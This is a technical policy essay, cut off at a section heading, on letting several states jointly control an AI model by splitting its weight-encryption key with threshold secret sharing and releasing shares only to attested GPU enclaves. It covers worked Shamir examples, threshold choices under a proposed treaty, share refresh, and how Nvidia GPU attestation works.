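# Releasing split decryption keys to attested GPU enclaves: a design for joint control of AI models by several states

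## The problem of joint control and the outline of the design

Joint control of an artificial intelligence (AI) model means that several states own the model together and none of them can run, copy or alter it alone. In one design, the member states keep the model encrypted and split the decryption key. Each member releases its part only to computer hardware that has proved which software it is running. No group of states operates such a system. Its components exist separately, some as commercial products and some as research prototypes, and policy researchers have begun to design systems that combine them.

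Much of the interest in shared models comes from their cost. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, project that a single leading training run will cost roughly $6.6 billion in 2028, and they urge mid-sized economies to pool their computing power, researchers and data. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a different group, in which the United States leads its allies. Whichever states join, the model has to run on machines located in some state's territory.

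### Why a voting rule does not stop the host

Abecassis and colleagues expect a joint project to have a few core facilities, fewer than the number of participating states. Only some members will therefore be host states, with physical access to the machines. A host can send police into the building, replace the staff, or order them to cooperate. Abecassis and colleagues also warn against relying on foreign computing providers, partly because a provider can exploit its physical access, though they allow that better hardware security may make this much harder. A member that falls out with a host state faces much the same risk.

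The host can also use its laws to take control. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) lists the tools with which the US government could take effective control of an AI company without formally nationalising it. One is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel firms to accept and prioritise defence contracts. On 24 February 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use it against the AI company Anthropic, as *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts. A senior defence official told Axios that the aim was to make Anthropic adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs without any safeguards (*Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*, 2026). This was only a threat, and it was made against a domestic company. Treaty partners could expect more restraint, since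 seizing their model would damage an alliance. But they would be relying on that restraint at the point when the model had become valuable enough for the host to gain by breaking the treaty.

A host can also shut its partners out by subtler means than seizure. In October 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) listed as an open question whether the administration's unpublished framework would bar American developers from sharing models with foreign governments at all.

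International projects usually deal with distrust of this kind through voting rules. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, takes as its precedent the consortium that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed a further 12.5% from other members. This gave the allies some influence over an organisation that the United States dominated. It helped that no member could take the network for itself. Members owned the earth stations on their own soil, but these were of little use without the shared satellites.

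A model is much easier to take, because it is a file. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte. A network link of 10 gigabits per second can move that in about 13 minutes, which is less time than a board of governors needs to meet. Once the host has a readable copy, the other members cannot stop it from working by outvoting the host.

Bostrom suggests two physical checks that go beyond voting. The first is to spread data centres and model weights over several countries, so that no government can seize everything. This is sensible for factories or oil fields, but for a model it protects the other members' access and does little to limit the host's. A government needs only one copy of the weights, and every additional host is another government that could take one. The second check is a remote kill switch. Each of M countries holds a cryptographic key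 and uses it to sign periodic messages to the data centres, whose machines keep running only while messages arrive from at least N countries. The switch can stop the processors in those data centres but not a copied file running elsewhere, so the members need some control over the file itself.

### Weights, keys and enclaves

The weights of a model are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a readable copy and enough hardware can run the model or train it further, including to remove its safeguards. Encryption at rest stores the weights in a form that is unreadable without a key. The model key is short, typically 256 bits (32 bytes). There are about 10^77 possible keys of that length, far too many to guess, so the host can safely keep the encrypted file on its own disks.

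The members now have to guard a 32-byte key instead of a terabyte of data, and the key is easy to divide. Each member receives a share, a string of data that reveals nothing about the key by itself. A threshold, written t of n, is the number of shares needed to use the key. If nine members set a threshold of six, any six of them form a quorum and can use the key, but five members who pool their shares learn nothing about it.

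Splitting the key protects the weights only while they are in storage. To run the model at a tolerable speed, a processor needs the decrypted weights, and the processor belongs to the host. Without a further safeguard, the states would hand the model to the host the first time they voted to run it.

The design also uses an enclave, or trusted execution environment, which is an area of a processor designed so that the machine's owner and operating system cannot read or change its contents. Phones use enclaves to guard fingerprint data, and cloud companies rent them out as "confidential computing". Enclaves also support attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement identifying itself and the firmware and software it has loaded. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes how this lets a distant party check that the expected program is running, and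 not a modified one, without inspecting the machine. The statement contains measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of the loaded code and settings, so changing one byte of the code changes the measurement.

The project encrypts the finished weights with the model key and deletes every readable copy. It then splits the key, gives one share to each member and destroys the original. When the members want to use the model, the host copies the encrypted file to its machines and starts the approved software inside an enclave, and the hardware signs an attestation. In each member state, a release service holds that member's share and passes the attestation to a verifier, a program that compares the reported measurements with reference values, which are the measurements of the agreed configuration of hardware, firmware, software and settings. If they match and the national authority approves,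 the release service encrypts its share so that only this enclave can read it, and sends it. Once enough shares have arrived, the software in the enclave rebuilds the key, decrypts the weights in protected memory and runs the model.

The design splits the decryption key rather than the model weights, partly because the key is much smaller. In the standard threshold schemes, a share is as long as the secret. If nine members shared the weights themselves, each would store a terabyte, and six of them would have to send a total of six terabytes each time the model started. Six shares of the key total 192 bytes.

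The members could instead cut the model into pieces and let each hold some of the layers. Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, tested how well this protects a model. They trained image classifiers and game-playing agents, wiped one part of each network, and measured how much retraining it took to restore the original performance, as a fraction of the original training. A value of 1 means that having the rest of the model saves a thief no training. The difficulty depended mainly on which part was missing and hardly at all on how many parameters it contained. Networks with residual connections, shortcuts that carry signals past a layer, were easier to complete than those without, which is discouraging because today's large language models have such connections. The experiments are old and the networks small, so the measured values are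 a poor guide to frontier models. They are also only upper bounds on the difficulty, because faster retraining methods probably exist. A rich state can retrain a missing layer, but it cannot recover a missing key share by retraining.

One advantage of splitting the model rather than the key is that each party can withdraw its consent at any moment, because every computation requires all of them to take part. In the key-release design, the members give their consent when the model is loaded.

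### What exists on paper and what has been built

The idea of joint cryptographic control over AI goes back at least to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which proposed that the riskiest training runs should start only after several parties had signed for them. The paper compared this to permissive action links, the locks that prevent one person from arming a nuclear weapon, and called the proposal speculative. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) applied the idea to the trained model instead. Under its "model locking", chips encrypt the weights during training, and a more advanced version would require several parties to authorise decryption jointly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how a model's owner can encrypt the weights with the public keys of specified chips, so that only those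 chips can decrypt and run the model.

The most concrete political plan is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The plan has nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Half of the computing power would be in the United States. "If technically feasible", the project would encrypt the weights and distribute parts to the founding members, and two thirds of them would have to agree to any decryption. The stated purpose is to guard against defection by the United States, for example an American takeover of the data centres once AGI exists. The plan treats theft by outsiders separately, with a general call for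 very strong information security.

Forethought's wording leaves open whether the "parts" are pieces of the encrypted file or shares of a key. A footnote in the newsletter version, *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests Shamir's secret sharing, the classic threshold scheme, "or a similar method", which points to shares of a key. Neither version specifies where the decrypted weights would go after a successful vote, a gap the attested enclave has to fill. The author presents the plan as work in progress on a line of research that will probably not continue, expects many of the specifics to be wrong, and has grown more hesitant about whether an international AGI project is desirable at all.

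The enclave half of the design has been demonstrated on a small scale. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with AI risk, and the start-up Mithril Security built a system for leasing a model to someone who cannot be trusted with the weights. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) calls the model's owner the custodian and the party that runs it on its own infrastructure the borrower. Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes the steps. The enclave starts on the borrower's machine without the model and sends an attestation to the custodian's server. If the attestation passes the server's check, the enclave and the server agree on an encryption key and the custodian sends the model. Before each query, the enclave software checks with the custodian's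 server that the user has budget left. If the custodian switches that server off, the enclave rejects all further queries.

The demonstration ran recognisably the same cycle, but it used COVIDNet, a small medical model, on Intel processors rather than the graphics processors (GPUs) that large models need. The Future of Life Institute says the system may not be deployable as it stands, because of its speed and because some hardware attacks still need mitigation. It also had a single custodian. The institute imagines the United States leasing models to its allies in this way, which is nearly the reverse of Forethought's problem, where the allies need protection from the United States. Replacing the one custodian with nine, one of which is also the borrower, is still only a proposal.

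Commercial enclaves are now available on AI hardware such as Nvidia's H100 GPU, and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* gives design principles for running a model inside enclaves to protect its weights, its users' data or both. These products are meant for customers who do not trust their cloud company. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of 20 mechanisms, judges that there is still a substantial, though narrowing, gap between this commercial attestation and a version that could resist a state with physical access. It found no prototype of multiparty cryptographic control over training runs, which is closely related to splitting a model's key, and listed basic unsettled questions, such as what happens when a signatory does not respond.

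### Who might attack it

Whether the design works depends on who is trying to defeat it. Five adversaries matter, and they differ in what they start with.

The outside thief is a non-member state or a criminal group that breaks in over networks or bribes insiders. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks securing weights against the most capable such attackers among the hardest problems in AI security. Encryption at rest helps a good deal because a stolen file is useless without the key. The thief has to obtain a quorum of key shares or compromise a running enclave.

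The host state starts with far more, since it has the machines and the encrypted file, its own share of the key, legal power over the staff, and as much time as it likes. If it extracts the weights from an enclave even once, the threshold no longer matters. Seals, guards from other member states, and tamper-responsive enclosures like those in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) can make extraction harder, but they are physical safeguards separate from the key scheme.

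A minority of members too small to meet the threshold can learn nothing about the key by pooling their shares. They may still be able to block use of the model. With a threshold of six out of nine, any four members can keep it switched off by refusing to release their shares. A minority that includes the host is more dangerous than its number of shares suggests, because it also has the host's access to the machines.

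The design does not protect against a colluding quorum. Six members who decide to cheat the other three can rebuild the key on any computer they choose, outside the enclaves, because their key shares combine in the same way whether they are conspiring or voting legitimately. The founders can raise the threshold to make such a conspiracy harder, but this also makes obstruction easier.

The last adversary is the chip manufacturer. An attestation is only as trustworthy as the keys used to sign it, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes how, in Nvidia's H100, those signing keys depend on other keys fused into the GPU at the factory. A manufacturer that misused the fused keys could certify an unprotected machine, and the release services would send their shares to it. A government with authority over the manufacturer could try to compel such misuse. Nvidia is an American company,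 so under Forethought's plan the largest host state would also have legal power over the company that certifies the hardware.

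## Splitting the model key among member states

Key splitting is the oldest technique in the design, and its security depends on mathematics rather than on anyone's hardware. The member states still have to decide who creates the key, which groups of states can use it, and how to replace a share when a member loses it or leaves.

### Sharing a number with a polynomial

In *How to Share a Secret*, Shamir (1979) splits a secret using a polynomial instead of the physical locks in a textbook puzzle. In the puzzle, eleven scientists want to lock their papers in a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. This takes 462 padlocks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. Nine states with a threshold of six would still need 126 locks.

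Two points fix a straight line and three points fix a parabola. In general, t points fix a polynomial of degree t − 1. To share a secret number S with threshold t, a dealer (the person or machine that makes the shares) picks t − 1 random coefficients and forms

f(x) = S + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖxᵏ, where k = t − 1

Member i receives the value f(i). The secret is f(0), which nobody receives. The dealer works modulo a prime number p, keeping only the remainder after division by p. This prime is larger than both the secret and the number of members.

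A small example uses p = 97, five members and a threshold of three. The secret is 42 and the random coefficients are 15 and 7, so f(x) = 42 + 15x + 7x². Member 1 receives f(1) = 64. Member 2 receives 3, the remainder when f(2) = 100 is divided by 97. Members 3, 4 and 5 receive 53, 20 and 1, calculated the same way.

Any three members can recover the secret as a weighted sum of their shares, with weights that depend only on which members take part. Wong and Wing (2001), in *Verifiable Secret Redistribution*, give the rule: to find the weight of member i, multiply together j/(j − i) for every other participating member j. For members 1, 2 and 3 the weights are 3, −3 and 1, and the sum is

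3 × 64 − 3 × 3 + 1 × 53 = 236

Dividing 236 by 97 leaves a remainder of 42. For some other trios the weights are fractions, which modular arithmetic turns into whole numbers. For instance, one third becomes 65, because 3 × 65 = 195, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97.

Suppose that only members 1 and 2 pool their shares, 64 and 3. From the same sum they can work out that the secret equals member 3's share plus 86, modulo 97. Member 3's share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 96, so the secret could still be any of those numbers, with equal probability. If the share is 53, the secret is 42. If it is 21, the secret is 10, and the polynomial 10 + 63x + 88x² passes through both of their points, as the true one does. More computing power, even a quantum computer, would not help them, because their two shares don't contain enough information to determine the secret.

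For a real 256-bit model key, the dealer uses a prime slightly larger than 2²⁵⁶ and otherwise proceeds in the same way.

### Who creates the key

The dealer sees the whole key. This may be acceptable inside a company, but among states it would give one member the whole key from the start. Pedersen (1992), in *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*, argues that distrust is usually mutual. A dealer who fully trusted one shareholder could simply give that shareholder the secret, so a dealer who splits it presumably does not, and the shareholders can be expected to distrust the dealer too. A dishonest dealer can keep a copy of the key and can also hand out bad shares. If some members receive shares that do not lie on the polynomial, only the coalitions that the dealer favours can rebuild the key, and the others find out when they first try.

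Verifiable secret sharing lets each member check its share on arrival. In Feldman's version (*A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing*, 1987), the dealer publishes a fixed base raised to the secret and to each coefficient. In the small example, the dealer can use powers of 16 modulo 389, which repeat every 97 steps. The dealer publishes 16⁴² = 25, 16¹⁵ = 278 and 16⁷ = 171. Member 2, who holds the share 3, computes 25 × 278² × 171⁴ and gets 206. Since 16³ also equals 206, the share is good. If the dealer had sent 4 instead, member 2 would have computed 16⁴ = 184 and noticed the mismatch. The same published values can be used to check the shares that members submit later. Without that check, if member 2 submitted 4 instead of 3, the sum would yield 39 instead of 42 and nobody could tell whose share was wrong.

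Recovering the secret 42 from the published 25 requires solving a discrete logarithm. This is easy with three-digit numbers and infeasible for ordinary computers at realistic sizes, but a large quantum computer could do it. AES-256, the standard cipher that would encrypt the weights, should withstand quantum computers. However, Brandão and Peralta (2026) warn in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, a US standards agency document, that publishing commitments of this type to an AES key would make the overall scheme vulnerable to quantum computers. An adversary could record the published values today and attack them once a large enough quantum computer exists.

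Pedersen's version closes this gap. The dealer blinds each published value with a second random number, so that every possible secret is consistent with what the dealer has published. However, a dealer who can solve discrete logarithms can then hand out inconsistent shares. Pedersen also proved that no scheme in which only the dealer sends messages can avoid both weaknesses. If even a dealer with unlimited computing power could not cheat, then t − 1 members could try values for one missing share until one passed the public check, and combine it with their own shares to recover the secret. Pedersen's version seems clearly better for a model that must stay secret for years, because a cheating dealer would need a quantum computer on the day of the ceremony, while an eavesdropper could attack unblinded values with one built decades later.

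The members can also create the key without a dealer, through distributed key generation. In Pedersen's protocol, each member picks a random number, splits it into shares, and sends every other member a signed share. A member that receives a bad share publishes it with the signature as proof. Otherwise, each member adds up the shares it has received. Because polynomials add point by point, these sums are shares of the total of all the random numbers, which is the key. If five members pick 20, 81, 5, 60 and 70, the total is 236 and the key is again 42, the remainder after dividing by 97, though no member has seen another's number. One member that picks honestly is enough to make the key random, provided that fewer than t of the others collude.

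In a related protocol that uses Feldman's published values, a member that sees the others' values before settling its own contribution can bias the result. *Secure Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems* (Gennaro, Jarecki and Krawczyk, 2007) showed that this simple protocol is still good enough for some purposes, including a threshold version of the Schnorr digital signature. Blinded values give a late member no information on which to base its contribution, which is another reason to prefer them for the model key.

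AES uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, so the machine that first encrypts the weights must hold both the whole key and the readable weights. If that machine is an ordinary server, its operator can keep a copy of either, which defeats the purpose of splitting the key. The first encryption must therefore also take place in an attested enclave. The members can generate the key jointly and release their shares to this enclave, or they can let the enclave create the key, encrypt the weights, split the key and erase its own copy. The second option is simpler, but it makes the enclave the dealer, so the members depend on its random number generator and on the code that makes the shares.

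Even this happens only after the weights have existed in readable form on the training cluster, and no key-sharing protocol can prove that nobody copied them there.

### Rebuilding the key or decrypting jointly

Shamir gives the example of a company that signs its cheques by machine. Three executives insert cards with their shares of the signing key, and the machine rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. The basic form of the joint AI design works the same way, with an enclave in place of the machine, so the complete key exists in one place while the enclave decrypts the weights.

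Threshold cryptography, as Brandão and Peralta define it, lets several parties jointly carry out an operation such as decryption without ever combining the key in one place. The members jointly generate a key pair. Everyone knows the public key, which can only encrypt, while the private key, the long-term secret, exists only as shares. The enclave that encrypts the weights picks a fresh model key, encrypts the file with it, and then encrypts the model key with the members' public key. The host can store this "wrapped" key next to the file. To load the model, each member applies its private share to the wrapped key and returns a partial result, and a quorum of partial results yields the model key.

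The small example shows why this works with ElGamal encryption, a classic public-key system. Suppose the members' private key is 42. The wrapped key includes a number c, and unwrapping it requires c⁴². Members 1, 2 and 3 return c⁶⁴, c³ and c⁵³. Whoever combines these raises them to the powers 3, −3 and 1 and multiplies the results. The exponents add up to 236 as before, so the product is c⁴², and nobody has ever calculated 42. The members have to encrypt their partial results for the enclave, since anyone who collects enough of these results can recover the model key.

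A host that breaks into the enclave gets the weights under either method, but threshold decryption limits the loss to that one file. The private key stays safe and can still protect other models, each with its own model key. Members who prefer to rebuild the key can get much the same protection by choosing a new key for each model, but they must then distribute new shares each time.

The case for waiting is that threshold decryption is less mature. ElGamal is vulnerable to quantum computers, and joint versions of the newer systems that resist them are harder to build. Brandão and Peralta invite proposals for ML-KEM, the agency's post-quantum standard for exchanging keys, but concentrate on its inner encryption step because they expect a joint version of the whole standard to be impractical. They also invite joint versions of AES itself, which could in principle decrypt the weights without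 any model key appearing anywhere. However, AES works on 16-byte blocks, and a one-terabyte model contains 62.5 billion of them, whereas they suggest 256 operations for tests with many operations.

By October 2026 NIST had listed 60 entries from three rounds of previews, and the deadlines for full submissions had not yet passed. Two teams propose joint AES, and others propose joint decryption for lattice-based systems and for HQC, another post-quantum system that NIST plans to standardise. A project that wanted post-quantum threshold decryption now would have to choose a design before the public review ends, whereas rebuilding a key inside an enclave needs only Shamir's polynomial.

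### Matching the threshold to the treaty

The mathematics works for any threshold, so choosing one is a political decision. Forethought's plan requires two thirds of the nine founding members to agree to any decryption, which makes the threshold six. Of the 130 possible coalitions of founders that meet this threshold, 37 do not include the United States.

The plan's voting rule gives the United States a veto, but the key split does not. Major decisions, including deploying a model and releasing its weights, need the support of both two thirds of the founders and two thirds of the votes, weighted by equity. The United States has 52% of the equity, the other eight founders have 15% between them, and other countries and investors can acquire the rest. No group can reach two thirds of the votes without the United States. However, 37 possible coalitions of founders that exclude it could decrypt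 a model that the treaty forbids them to deploy.

The founders may want the other eight states to be able to use the model without the United States, as insurance against an American refusal to let anyone use it. But the plan's stated reason for splitting the weights is to stop the United States from taking the model for itself. A rule with an American veto would do that equally well, though the other eight could then not use the model without American consent. A country that had insisted on a veto over board decisions seems unlikely to accept a key-splitting rule without one.

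If only the founders vote, the two conditions are met when the United States and at least five of the other eight founders agree. The United States holds 52 of the 67 votes, or 78%, so the two-thirds vote passes exactly when it agrees. The second condition requires six founders, so at least five others must join it. This allows 93 coalitions.

The members can build this rule by giving the United States a random number R, subtracting R from the key, and sharing the difference among the other eight with a threshold of five. In the small example, if the key is 42 and R is 80, the difference is 59 modulo 97. The other eight members together can recover 59, but without R they learn nothing about the key. The United States and four partners have R but know nothing about the difference, so they cannot recover the key either.

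Shamir describes another method, which gives important members several shares. With twelve shares and a threshold of nine, the United States would hold four and the other eight members one each, so recovering the key would require the United States and at least five others. Because this is an ordinary threshold scheme, the standard protocols for generating and refreshing shares apply directly. The two-part method is more flexible because it can combine any two conditions. For example, the founders could split one part by votes and the other by membership.

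A key split does not change automatically when voting shares change. Forethought's plan calls for selling equity in stages, and if the remaining 33% all went to countries with voting rights, the nine founders together would hold 67%, barely above two thirds. If even one founder with an average share were absent, the rest would then need outside votes to reach two thirds, but the old split would still let the United States and five others decrypt.

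The draft treaty attached to the plan has a worse mismatch. It requires two thirds of the votes for major decisions but omits the separate requirement that two thirds of the founders agree. If only founders voted, the United States could decide alone to deploy a model. The other members could then stop the deployment only by withholding their key shares, which might break the treaty.

### Secrecy against availability

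A higher threshold makes the key harder to steal and easier to lose. The table shows the share of time that enough members' release services would be running to use the key, if each service works 95% of the time and failures are independent.

| Rule | Shares a thief needs | Smallest group that can block use | Key available | Unavailable per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 5 members | 99.997% | 17 minutes |
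| 6 of 9 | 6 | 4 members | 99.94% | 5.6 hours |
| 7 of 9 | 7 | 3 members | 99.2% | 3 days |
| 8 of 9 | 8 | 2 members | 92.9% | 26 days |
| 9 of 9 | 9 | 1 member | 63.0% | 135 days |
| US and 5 of 8 | 6, including the US part | US alone, or 4 others | 95.0% | 18 days |

Requiring unanimity would leave the key unusable for more than a third of the year, even if every government wanted to use it. The American veto also makes the whole project as unreliable as a single release service. The United States could reduce this risk by running several copies of its service, or by splitting its part among, say, three agencies so that any two could act. The figure for six of nine is probably too optimistic, because services that run the same software can fail on the same day and a diplomatic crisis can take several members offline together.

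Losing one part of a split key can make decryption permanently impossible. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to annul an online election for this reason, as Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* describes. Three trustees each held part of the key for decrypting the votes, and the system needed all three parts. One trustee, Moti Yung, irretrievably lost his, even though he is a leading expert on this problem and co-wrote one of the main papers on protecting shares over time. Turner, an editor at the news outlet Digit, reported that the repeat election would need any two of the three trustees, who would receive clearer written procedures.

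The society could ask its members to vote again, but a project that lost its model key would be left with a terabyte of data it could not decrypt and would have to pay for another training run. With a threshold of six out of nine, the member states can lose three shares and still recover the key. However, any four of them can destroy the model by erasing their shares, which is a more drastic power than refusing to release them. Under the rule that gives the United States a veto, it could destroy the model alone.

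### Refreshing shares and changing the membership

A threshold of six protects against an attacker who can steal five shares, but an attacker with several years might steal shares one at a time until it has six. Shamir's remedy was to replace the polynomial with a new one that has the same secret. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) turned this into a protocol that the members can run among themselves without rebuilding the key.

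To refresh their shares, the members add a random polynomial whose value at zero is zero. In the small example, this is 30x + 11x². Its values for the five members are 41, 7, 92, 5 and 37, and adding them modulo 97 turns the old shares 64, 3, 53, 20 and 1 into 8, 10, 48, 25 and 38. The first three new shares give 3 × 8 − 3 × 10 + 48 = 42, so the secret has not changed. But a thief who stole the first two shares before the refresh and the third one after it would calculate 37. In the actual protocol, every member contributes its own random polynomial, so that nobody knows the total, and then erases its old share. Herzberg and colleagues give the example of a secret that has to last five years. With a weekly refresh, an attacker has one week instead of five years to steal enough shares.

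The protocol must also protect the channels between members. An attacker who has stolen a member's communication keys can impersonate that member, so Herzberg and colleagues renew those keys as well.

Their guarantee holds only if the attacker controls fewer than half of the members in any period. For nine members that means at most four, which suits a threshold of five. A threshold of six is meant to keep the key secret from five colluding members, but five is a majority. If all five sabotaged a refresh, the four honest members could not rebuild the secret. *Brief Announcement* (Dolev, ElDefrawy and colleagues, 2016) studies how to refresh shares when most of the holders may be dishonest. There is no standard to use instead. Brandão and Peralta require submitters to discuss how they would handle an attacker who moves from member to member, but not to provide a mechanism.

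The protocol by Herzberg and colleagues can also restore a lost share, because any t shares determine the polynomial and therefore its value at the missing point. The other members mask their shares with a random polynomial that is zero at that point and send the masked values to the member that lost its share. That member can then calculate its own share without learning anything about the other shares. The protocol cannot restore a mandatory American part, because the other eight members do not have enough information to reconstruct it. The United States would need its own backup.

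New members are easy to add if the threshold stays the same, because the existing members can calculate another point on the polynomial. But if the project grew from nine members to twelve and kept the threshold at six, half of the members could decrypt the model. To keep the threshold at two thirds of the members, the project would have to raise it to eight, which requires a new polynomial of a higher degree.

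Wong and Wing describe how to move a secret to a different set of members and a different threshold without rebuilding it. Each member of an old quorum treats its share as a secret and splits it among the new members, who combine the pieces using the usual weights. Suppose members 1, 2 and 3 of the small example hand over to a new group of three with a threshold of two. They split their shares 64, 3 and 53 with the lines 64 + 10x, 3 + 20x and 53 + 5x. Combining the lines with the weights 3, −3 and 1 gives 42 − 25x modulo 97, so the new shares are 17, 89 and 64. Any two of them determine the line and so the secret, 42.

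The new members check that each old member split its share correctly and that the old shares belong to the secret. These checks have limits that would matter among rival states. They require an old threshold of more than half the old membership, a full quorum of honest old members, and honesty from every new member. The new members can detect a false contribution but cannot tell who made it, so they have to start again with a different quorum. With three saboteurs among nine old members, only one of the 84 possible quorums of six is free of them. The checks also publish values that a quantum computer could reverse, so a project with a long-lived AES key would need to replace these checks.

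A member that leaves the project is a harder problem because it can keep its old share. Shamir observes that a share is deleted only when its departing holder also loses access to it, and a state cannot prove that it has kept no copy. The remaining members can refresh their shares and exclude the leaver, whose old share does not fit the new polynomial. But the old polynomial still yields the same key, so if the leaver and five others have kept their old shares, they can recover the key at any time. To rule this out, at least four of the eight remaining members must have erased their old shares.

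The members can also re-encrypt the weights under a new key inside an enclave, so that the old shares cannot decrypt new copies of the file. But any six of the old shares can still decrypt an old copy, and a departing host state has one on its own disks.

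## How a GPU enclave proves what it is running

Releasing the key requires trust in hardware, although splitting it does not. Before a member sends its share, its verifier must determine from signed messages alone what a machine in another country is running. On today's AI servers this takes two attestations, one from the main processor (CPU) and one from the GPU, because a GPU cannot form an enclave by itself.

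### Why the GPU depends on the main processor

A GPU does most of the arithmetic in an AI model, but software on the CPU reads the files, loads the weights and tells the GPU what to calculate. This software works through a driver that has full control over the GPU, so a host that could alter the driver could make the GPU copy the weights back out. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) analysed Nvidia's GPU enclaves from the outside and concluded that any breach on the CPU side also undermines the GPU's protection.

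Nvidia's enclaves therefore work only with a CPU that can run a confidential virtual machine, meaning a whole virtual computer inside an enclave. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor, the program that divides one machine among several virtual ones, can read everything inside them. A CPU with confidential computing encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a temporary key that the hypervisor never receives. Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) as suitable technologies. For AMD, it recommends the newer version, SEV-SNP, which also guards against tampering with the memory. With either company's technology, the host still launches the virtual machine and can switch it off at any time.

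### From the disk to the GPU's memory

Software inside the confidential virtual machine reads the encrypted file from the host's disks into private memory. Once it has rebuilt the model key from the members' shares, it decrypts the weights in that memory.

The weights then have to cross PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its devices. Engineers debugging new chips routinely record traffic on this connection with analysers, and a host could do the same. The GPU also has no access to the virtual machine's private memory. The driver therefore encrypts the weights a second time, with a session key shared with the GPU, and puts them in a "bounce buffer", ordinary memory that both the GPU and the host can read. A copy engine in the GPU fetches the encrypted data and decrypts it into a protected region of the GPU's memory.

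The driver and the GPU create their session keys at start-up using a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret over a line that others can overhear. On an H100, Gu and colleagues counted 44 keys for different channels and directions, 32 of them for the copy engines. The cipher attaches a tag to each message, so the receiver notices any change. Both ends also count the messages, so if the host resends a recorded message, it fails the check. The encryption slows data transfer to the GPU but hardly slows the GPU's calculations.

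The GPU must be able to read the weights in its memory to use them. The H100 does not encrypt this memory and relies on a firewall that rejects requests from outside the protected region. Sources disagree about whether Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts its memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) states that Blackwell's B100 does, though its experiments did not include one. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026), which tested Blackwell's B300, describes its memory as firewalled but not encrypted. It cites an analysis by Gu and colleagues, who worked on an H100. The B300's nearly unchanged speed is consistent with unencrypted memory but does not prove it. The member states should probably assume that the weights are unencrypted in GPU memory. To read them there, an attacker would still have to open the chip's package and probe the connections inside it, which Gu and colleagues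 consider difficult and very likely to destroy the chip.

### How the GPU identifies itself

Nvidia burns a unique secret key, the device identity key, into each GPU during manufacturing. According to Gu and colleagues, only the GPU's own security processor can read it. Nvidia also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU.

Each time the GPU starts, it goes through secure boot. A small, unalterable program built into the chip checks Nvidia's signature on the next piece of firmware and runs it only if the signature is valid. That firmware checks the next piece in the same way, and so on through several small processors inside the GPU. On an H100, the sequence runs from a foundation security processor to the GPU system processor, which manages the chip, and then to the security processor, called SEC2. Some servers add an external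 security chip at the start of the sequence.

Secure boot blocks firmware that Nvidia hasn't signed, but a remote verifier also needs to know which of Nvidia's many versions the GPU has loaded. The GPU derives an attestation key from its built-in secret and measurements of the loaded firmware, so different firmware would produce a different key. The device identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, which links the GPU's current state to its permanent identity.

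The verifier now has a chain of five certificates to check:

| Certificate | What it vouches for | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The key that signs this GPU's reports | The GPU |
| Device identity | The individual GPU | The GPU |
| Provisioner | The Nvidia authority that certifies individual GPUs | The driver |
| Model | An intermediate link to Nvidia's root | The driver |
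| Root | Nvidia itself, by its own signature | The verifier's own copy |

The driver also supplies a root certificate, but the verifier discards it. Anyone can create a root certificate and sign a false chain with it, so a compromised driver could otherwise make a fake GPU pass as genuine. The verifier then depends on an online Nvidia service to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

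If the chain is valid, the verifier requests the attestation report and sends a nonce, a random number used only once. The GPU includes the nonce in the report before signing it, as *EnclaveX* (2026) describes, which stops the host from answering with an old report. On the H100, the report contains 64 measurement records, each with a hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration. It also lists the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware.

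The verifier uses those version numbers to download the matching reference files from Nvidia, checks Nvidia's signature on the files, and compares the reported hashes with the values the files allow. The GPU fails the check if any hash doesn't match. If they all match, the software in the virtual machine can set the GPU to its ready state, which the GPU must be in before it can run programs on protected data.

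This procedure is designed for a customer who trusts Nvidia's judgement about its own firmware. The verifier downloads the reference file for the version the GPU reports, so a GPU with an old, flawed driver can still match unless Nvidia has withdrawn that file. The member states would need a shorter list of versions that they had approved themselves. The GPU's report also covers only the GPU, so a match does not verify the AI software that will receive the weights, because that software starts on the CPU.

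### Attesting the virtual machine and tying the reports together

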